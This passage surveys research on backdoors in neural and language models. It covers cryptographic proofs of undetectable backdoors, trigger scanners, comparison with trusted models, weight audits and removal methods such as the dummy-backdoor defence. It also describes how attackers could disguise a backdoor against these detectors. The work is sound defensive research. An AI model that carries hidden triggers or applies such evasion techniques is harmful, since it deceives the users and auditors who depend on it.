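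The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to calculate but impractical to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. If they do exist, nobody without the signing key can feasibly find any input on which the original and altered models differ. Having the weights doesn't make such an input easier to find, but it might reveal the signature checker, which the attacker hasn't tried to hide.

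The white-box proof covers much simpler networks. One type, called random Fourier features, has a single hidden layer of cosines with random weights and a trained final layer. The attacker trains the final layer honestly on the client's data and tampers only with the random weights, choosing them so that adding one secret pattern to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign.

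Suppose two cosines have values of 0.8 and −0.3, and the final layer gives them weights of 1 and 2. The score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the model approves the loan. Adding the secret pattern changes the score to −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2, and the model rejects it. No efficient test can distinguish the tampered numbers from random ones, provided that certain lattice problems, which concern grids of points in many dimensions, are as hard as cryptographers believe. A similar proof covers another type of network with one hidden layer, under a different hardness assumption.

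A bank that checked every step of the training would therefore also have to check where the random numbers came from. However, this backdoor is easier to copy than the signature one, because anyone who sees an input with and without the secret pattern can subtract one from the other to recover the pattern and reuse it.

### What the proof leaves open for language models

These results show that an attacker can build some backdoors that an inspector can't detect, but not that every backdoor is undetectable. The white-box proof does not cover current language models, which have many trained layers. Goldwasser and colleagues also left open whether their white-box backdoors could survive further training.

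Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also point out that someone without the cosine network's secret pattern can efficiently find adversarial examples that work even better than the attacker's. The undetectable backdoor therefore gives its owner no special power.

One backdoor does give its owner an advantage in deep networks. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power would have little chance of telling the tampered weights from untampered ones. But the first layer must be random and stay fixed, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The secret also has a narrower use, which is to let the attacker make a large change to an input that barely affects the output.

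A 2024 construction by Kalavasis and colleagues extends white-box undetectability to language models. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, it relies on a method of scrambling programs that is far too inefficient for practical use. In the proof, even the models without a backdoor must contain scrambled programs, so the result doesn't apply to the models people download today.

Backdoors are harder to detect in image models. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in ordinary pre-trained image classifiers, and the triggers worked more than 93% of the time on one standard dataset. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector with that advantage might, for example, flag 62% of tampered models and 50% of clean ones. Fine-tuning did not reliably remove the backdoors.

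The proof compares the tampered model with a slightly noisy copy of the original. A checksum of the original would still expose the change, unless the publisher had planted the backdoor before release.

An outsider who can only poison training data has less freedom. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that any training procedure that teaches a model to recognise triggers from labelled examples is also a way to learn the rule for recognising them. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and recover the rule, so an attacker cannot use poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

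Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fit this argument. When the rule depended on one secret position in a list of numbers, the attacked models learned it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule depended on a secret combination of all the positions, both sides stayed near 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

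The defender in this proof needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, which a firm that has just downloaded a model doesn't have. Kaneko also tested a tool that searches for triggers, which found good enough examples for fairly complicated rules. But the search targeted the attacker's exact response, which the firm wouldn't know either. The result is more useful to someone investigating an attack than to someone choosing a model. It also doesn't apply to a publisher who edits the weights directly.

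### Searching for the trigger

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* announced research in February 2026 on a practical scanner that looks for side effects of poisoning. Backdoored models tend to memorise and leak the examples used to poison them, including the trigger (The Hacker News, 2026). A trigger also makes the model's output much less random and changes its attention pattern.

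The scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text, looks for phrases that recur, and ranks them by these signs. It doesn't need to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour in advance. Matsuoka reports that in a test with six models that wrote insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of them.

A small firm could plausibly use this approach because it requires no training or clean reference model. It does need the weights and the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. AI News adds that the scanner can't repair a model, so the main option after a warning is to discard it.

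An attacker who knows how the scanner works could avoid a fixed phrase, or train the model to ignore near misses. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorised poison in their own backdoored model. A scan that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

A recipient can also try to provoke the behaviour without the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues ran the SilentCall models on ordinary requests at a high temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely words more often. At the highest temperature, the poisoned models made the malicious call in 2% to 4% of trials, while a benign model never made it in 12,000 trials across the settings tested. At a 2% rate, 200 trials would have a 98% chance of producing at least one malicious call.

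This test needs only the weights and a way to recognise the call. The team was searching for a command they had planted themselves, but a recipient would need a general detector for dangerous commands, and high temperatures also produce a lot of nonsense. Extra training that penalised the malicious call on ordinary requests made it appear less often but did not eliminate it.

### Comparing a suspect with a trusted model

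Haselhorst and colleagues look for unusual processing inside the suspect model instead of unusual answers. They fine-tune a public model that they believe is clean to reproduce the suspect model's internal features on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but has no examples from which to learn the hidden behaviour. The two models should then differ most on prompts that contain the trigger or something close to it.

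One suspect model quoted Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when a user expressed an obsession with the series. The team compared it with another model on 518 groups of prompts written without knowledge of any backdoor. The group about Harry Potter showed the largest difference, which would have given an auditor a good clue, even though its prompts did not meet the trigger's exact condition.

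Across eight backdoored models, the method's ranking scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect and random orderings averaged 0.17 to 0.31. These are not detection rates. An auditor who examined the top 5% of groups would have about 26 to read for every model, including a clean one. The ranking helps an auditor choose where to look, but someone still has to decide whether the differences are harmful.

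The team also tested an attacker who knew about the method and trained the Harry Potter model to keep its internal features close to those of the public model. The attacker did this on two sets of prompts, and the table shows the results for the wider set.

| Strength of the disguise | Trigger works | Backdoor fires when it should not | Rank of the Harry Potter group out of 518 |
|---|---|---|---|
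| None | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Low | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| Medium | 31% | 4% | 22 |
| High | 13% | 2% | 86 |

Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that the attacker can't hide the backdoor without weakening it. Their results show this, but a trigger that works 48% of the time could still be very useful to an attacker, and at that strength the Harry Potter group had already fallen out of the top 26. The 8% of false activations might reveal the backdoor, but one example is too little evidence that the method resists a determined attacker.

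The method also works poorly when the trigger is a meaningless password, because there are no related topics for an auditor to notice. It requires a clean public model and a short fine-tuning run for each suspect model. A firm without its own clean model could use another developer's, but if both models were trained on the same poisoned web pages, they might share the backdoor and show little difference.

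Pallakonda and colleagues instead measured how far the distribution of weights had moved from the base model's, both in a SilentCall model and in one fine-tuned by the same recipe on only the clean conversations. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between a model and its base in the share of weights below any given value. For example, if 50.0% of the base model's weights and 50.7% of the suspect model's are below zero, the gap at zero is 0.007.

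| Model size | Largest movement, benign | Largest movement, poisoned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| 8 billion weights | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

The poisoned model moved further than the benign one at both sizes, even after the same number of training steps. But the larger benign model moved about four times as far as the smaller poisoned one, so an auditor can't use one cut-off for all models. The audit also has no established false-alarm rate. To estimate one, the team would have to train many benign models and see how often two of them differ by a ratio such as 1.46.

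A hub might be able to afford the extra training, but it would also need suitable clean data and the publisher's training recipe. A dishonest publisher could give a false recipe, and the team did not test how closely the auditor's training must match the publisher's for the audit to work. A firm that could train its own benign version might have reason to use that version instead of the published one.

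### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender might be able to remove even an undetectable backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing hands without first checking them for germs. The method queries the model only on random inputs, then combines the outputs to work out the answer the user wants.

Suppose a program adds numbers correctly except on a few secret pairs, and the user wants 37 + 45. The user picks a random number, such as 20, and asks the program for 37 + 20 and 45 − 20. The program returns 57 and 25, and the user asks it to add them, which gives 82. The program never receives the original pair. Some of the random questions may also get wrong answers, so the user repeats the process with other random numbers and takes the most common result.

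A similar method works for a model whose outputs should follow a straight line. The defender could predict the value at position 0 by asking the model for the values at 1 and 2. If they are 10 and 12, the value at 0 should be 8. A false answer planted at 0 doesn't affect this prediction, because the defender never asks the model for that value. But small errors grow. If both answers may be off by up to 0.1, the prediction may be off by up to 0.3.

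The paper proves versions of this for linear functions, polynomials and a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. The protection holds even if the attacker knows the method, and the defender needs neither the weights nor a clean reference model. But the correct answers must approximately follow one of these kinds of function, and the model must be accurate on most inputs. Nobody has shown that the correct answers in face recognition or text generation do so, so the method doesn't yet help the lock firm.

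Adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers is simpler, and the 2022 paper proposed a version of it. It works only if the noise is larger than the change that sets off the backdoor. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender adds can design a backdoor that takes a larger change to set off.

### Adding a backdoor in order to remove one

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to remove an unknown backdoor from a language model by planting a second backdoor and then removing it. The method relies on the paper's finding that backdoors with the same purpose change a model's internal features in similar ways, even when their triggers differ. The method removed backdoors that made chat models answer harmful requests.

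The defender first trains the model to answer harmful requests that contain a known dummy trigger while still refusing the others, then trains it to refuse requests with the dummy trigger too. This second step also weakens the unknown backdoor, because the two backdoors share some internal processing. In the main experiments, each step used 200 examples with the dummy trigger.

In nine tests on models that already had a backdoor, the method cut the attack success rate from 55–93% to 0–7%. The table compares it with other defences on a Llama model with 8 billion weights.

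| Defence | Random string as trigger | Shakespearean style as trigger | Sentence structure as trigger | Usefulness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% | 5.0–5.3 |
| Training on ordinary refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% | 5.3–5.4 |
| Rounding weights to 4 bits | 83% | 88% | 69% | 4.8–5.1 |
| BEEAR, an earlier removal method | 8% | 59% | 16% | 1.6–4.7 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% | 5.2–5.4 |

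The method kept this model useful, but it lowered a Mistral model's usefulness score from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2. Each success rate comes from 99 harmful requests, and the team counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success for the attacker. Small errors in that count can't explain an improvement this large.

A recipient can use this method without a clean reference model, and it needs only modest computing power because only an adapter is trained. But the recipient also has to know what the attacker wanted, which is harder. Planting and removing a dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it answer harmful requests. A firm could use several dummies with different purposes, but each would add work and might make the model less useful.

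Iwahana and colleagues did not test the defence against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker could try to build a backdoor that changes the model's internal features in an unusual way, so that removing the dummy leaves the backdoor intact. The firm would have trouble noticing that the backdoor had survived, because it can't measure how often an unknown trigger still works.
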